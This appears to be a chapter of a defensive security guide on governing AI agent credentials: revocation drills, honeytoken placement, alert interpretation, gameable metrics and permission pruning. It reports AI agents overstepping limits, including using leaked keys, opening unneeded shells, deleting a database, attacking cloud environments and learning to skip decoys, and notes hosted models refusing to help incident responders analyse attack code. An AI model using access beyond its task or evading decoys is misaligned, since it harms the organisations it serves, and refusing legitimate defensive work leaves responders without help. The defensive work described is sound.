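*Governing AI Agent Identities* (Borah, 2026) recommends measuring how long a credential remains useful after it is compromised. Suppose a tester at the retailer uses a copy of a test token on an outside machine at 02:10 on a Saturday. The alert arrives at 02:16. The on-call engineer answers at 02:31 and disables the token at 02:38, but the last session opened with it doesn't end until 02:52. The engineer takes 7 minutes to disable the token after answering, but a thief would have had 42 minutes of access. The last session ends 36 minutes after the alert, which misses the target for an issuing credential.

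The engineer should follow the same order as in a real emergency. A working job in staging should also depend on the test token, so that the engineer has to deal with the outage when the token is revoked. Holding the drill on a weekend also tests the alerting. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

Even 30 minutes may be too slow. SecurityBrief UK reports that ten leading models attacked an AWS environment in research by Tracebit, which sells decoys. The models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and decoys gave about eight minutes' warning. An engineer woken at night will rarely act that fast, so the team should also time automated revocations.

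### Where to place honeytokens

Honeytokens can provide that warning. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces the idea to Spitzner, whose categories included fake credentials, user accounts, files and database records. Decoy credentials suit this purpose best because agents look for real ones.

A decoy has to be where an intruder would look. In Ghifiardi's first experiment, the service had two decoys, a fake backup file and a fake internal API, but a debug page leaked a real key. The agent ignored both decoys, took the real key and exported the records in six requests. Ghifiardi then removed the leak and put a decoy key in its place. A smaller model used the decoy key in 19 of 20 sessions.

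The retailer can put one honeytoken in each of these places:

- the environment variables of the coding agent's job
- the environment variables of the worker that opens review files
- the secret store, in a folder that no job needs
- the original support mailbox, in an email like the one that held the hosting token

Each location should hold a different decoy, so that an alert shows which location someone read. For build jobs, tl;dr sec describes a free GitHub Action from Tracebit that plants decoy AWS credentials and server login keys in the usual files, the environment variables and the runner's memory. The team should pin it to a commit like any other action.

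An agent's normal work must not trigger the alarm. The prototype in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) keeps real credentials in the software that runs the agent's tools and puts decoys only in the text the model can see, so an ordinary tool call never uses a decoy.

### What an alert means

An alert means that something read the place where a decoy credential was planted and tried to use it. Do (2026), who works for Zscaler, which sells decoys, treats every such alert in *No Hacker Required* as a confirmed threat, on the grounds that no legitimate user has a reason to touch a decoy. But Ghifiardi found a case in which a legitimate agent that already had the correct key fetched the debug page, used the key it found there instead, and lost its access.

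The cause could therefore be an intruder, the retailer's own agent going outside its task, or a scanner that tests every key it finds. Either of the first two justifies stopping the job at once. Ghifiardi recommends a narrow, reversible response, and the lab cut off only the client that used the decoy, for 15 minutes. In one cloud test, the service refused a client's valid token within 303 milliseconds of that client logging in to a decoy server, while another client completed all 100 of its requests. This is a single measurement, but it shows that the response can be much faster than a person's.

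The Cloud Security Alliance's July briefing favours decoys for two reasons, which Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote it, sets out in a SANS post. First, the agents' early probing of Hugging Face produced many signals that were each too weak to escalate, whereas the use of a decoy is a strong signal by itself. Second, agents can't easily tell a working credential from a fake. Cox (2026), in *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach*, quotes another argument from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, that attackers slow down when they are unsure which credentials are safe to use.

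The argument about weak signals holds up well, but the claim that agents can't spot fakes may not last. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites work in which attacking agents skip machines they suspect of being decoys, and Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) concedes that more capable models are harder to deceive. In Tracebit's tests, agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs despite ordinary decoys. Adding nine traps designed to mislead agents or waste their time cut this to 13 of 70, but one model, Astra, still succeeded in 8 of 10 runs.

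Decoys are also a poor substitute for narrowing credentials. In Ghifiardi's main experiment, the model stole the records in all 20 sessions when the leak was open and in none when it was closed. Adding a decoy to the closed version prevented no further thefts, though it identified the attacker. The experiment used one small model and one mock service, so the exact rates won't apply to stronger agents.

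### Four measures and how to game them

| Measure | How a team can game it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Routes to the worst outcomes | Leave an entry point off the list | Pick a job at random and list its credentials |
| Static credentials in tier 1 | Merge several keys into one broader key, or move a key to a lower tier | Compare what each remaining key permits with last quarter |
| Share of credentials with an owner | Name one manager for all of them | Ask five owners what would break without theirs |
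| Median time to revoke | Drill only on easy credentials | Let the reviewer choose, and report the slowest result too |

The retailer's new release job is still a route, because it downloads outside packages and can publish the plug-in. If the retailer left that job off the list, it could claim to have cut its seven routes to none. It could also report no static credentials in tier 1 by counting only those its agents can reach, but that would leave out the token-signing key.

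Clear ownership matters because, as GitGuardian describes, an exposed credential can stay live while three teams work out who owns it. The slowest drill time should be reported with the median, because four drills that take 4, 5, 6 and 7 minutes and a fifth that takes 9 hours have a median of 6 minutes.

The number of rotations is a bad measure. If the retailer had replaced all eight of its original credentials every month and changed nothing else, it would have reported 96 rotations a year but removed only one of the seven routes.

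Time to revocation doesn't show whether a credential's scope is limited. Borah argues that it can stand in for every other measure, because a team can't revoke quickly without a current inventory, known owners and limited scope. But a team can disable an administrator key in a minute despite its broad scope, and even a minute can be too slow, since the PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds.

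### Cutting permissions from usage logs

To narrow access further, teams can check usage logs for permissions that jobs don't use and remove them. AWS records when a role last tried to use each service, going back at least 400 days. In an AWS example, an administrator removes a testing role's unused write permissions after 12 days of records.

Twelve days of logs may be enough for a nightly job, but logs miss rare but necessary actions. AWS's searchable event history covers 90 days, so it has about a 25% chance of including a job that runs once a year. The permission to restore a backup is the one the team would least want to be missing during an outage, but if the retailer restores a backup once every three years, even 400 days of records have only about a 37% chance of including a restore.

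Logs can also make a permission look necessary when it isn't. The last-used dates include refused attempts, so AWS directs administrators to its full log, CloudTrail, to see which requests succeeded. An agent may also have used a permission its task didn't need, like the agent in Goel's experiment that opened a shell to edit files. The team should therefore compare the logs with the credential's written purpose, then cut in stages:

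1. List the permissions that nobody has used for as long as the records go back.
2. Ask the owner about year-end reports, restores and emergency shutdowns.
3. Block the unused permissions in staging with a separate rule that the team can remove in a minute.
4. Apply the rule to one production job and watch for refusals through the next month-end.
5. Extend the rule to similar jobs, and delete the permissions themselves after a full year.
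6. Move rare but necessary permissions to a role that a person can activate for an hour.

AWS's *Example scenarios for using last accessed information* leaves the balance between access and restriction to the administrator, and the harm tiers can help with that decision. If a job has an unexplained permission to read every secret, the team should block that permission today, even though something may break. An unused permission to post chat messages can wait for the full procedure.

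Some jobs will still break, and releases that need an approver will take longer. Workarounds are the worst problem, because an engineer whose job fails at night may restore its old administrator role and forget to remove it. A temporary role that expires automatically is safer, and frequent use of it suggests that the team removed too many permissions. The monthly tests should catch any broad access that remains.

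### An order of work for a small team

The "Do" column quotes the items on decoys from a Cloud Security Alliance (2026) press release, which summarises the briefing's actions for security leaders. The briefing is for organisations of all sizes and doesn't rank individual credentials, so the last column applies the harm ranking to the retailer.

| When | The briefing's actions | What the harm ranking adds |
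|---|---|---|
| This week | Form a response team with an executive owner, list high-risk agents, block their outgoing connections by default, set up an emergency shutdown, reduce standing credentials and check that logs are complete | Limit the store token first, stop the hosting token from deleting backups, and replace the emailed copy |
| This month | Link alerts across agents and systems, check that an AI model will analyse malicious code, test recovery from clean images and plant the first decoys | Split the build job, give each pipeline its own account, narrow the assistant's mailbox and run the acceptance tests |
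| This quarter | Rehearse an agent attack, set an interim standard for agents, bring their identities into normal access reviews and extend decoys across all systems | Replace static keys from tier 1 down, put the payment key behind a broker, run a revocation drill and begin cuts from usage logs |

The check on AI models is included because hosted models refused to analyse the attack code for Hugging Face's responders, who switched to an open-weight model. A retailer with four engineers may be better off asking an outside incident-response firm whether the firm has a model ready. The retailer can also use the revocation drill as its rehearsal and keep only a few decoys, because each decoy needs an inventory entry and someone to answer its alerts.

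### Comparing the checklist with the maturity model

The checklist sets out what to do and by when, whereas the five-stage maturity model on the Alliance's site describes how well an organisation controls its agents' identities. Borah, who wrote the model, works for the security vendor Akto.

| Stage | What the organisation has | Where the retailer stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Untracked | No inventory or owners | Before its inventory |
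| 2. Discovered | A list of identities, with their scope not yet assessed | Passed |
| 3. Contextualized | An owner, a purpose and measured permissions for each | Now |
| 4. Right-sized | Minimal, time-limited access that the team can revoke in real time | Partly |
| 5. Governed | All of this applied automatically to each new agent | Not yet |

The retailer has narrowed access considerably but hasn't reached stage 4. That stage requires a tested way to revoke access within seconds, and the retailer's drill took 42 minutes. It also requires each credential to expire sooner than the organisation would normally detect misuse. The payment key never expires, so the retailer can't meet that requirement until the provider offers credentials that expire soon enough.

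Borah warns that organisations often claim stage 4 because they have bought a secrets manager, even though storing a credential safely doesn't narrow its access. The model also lacks an order of priority for fixing credentials. A company could bring ninety minor tokens to stage 4 and leave one administrator key at stage 1, so it should report the stage of its tier 1 credentials separately. Stage 5 matters most to companies where teams deploy new agents faster than anyone can review them. The retailer has only a few agents and can review each new one by hand.
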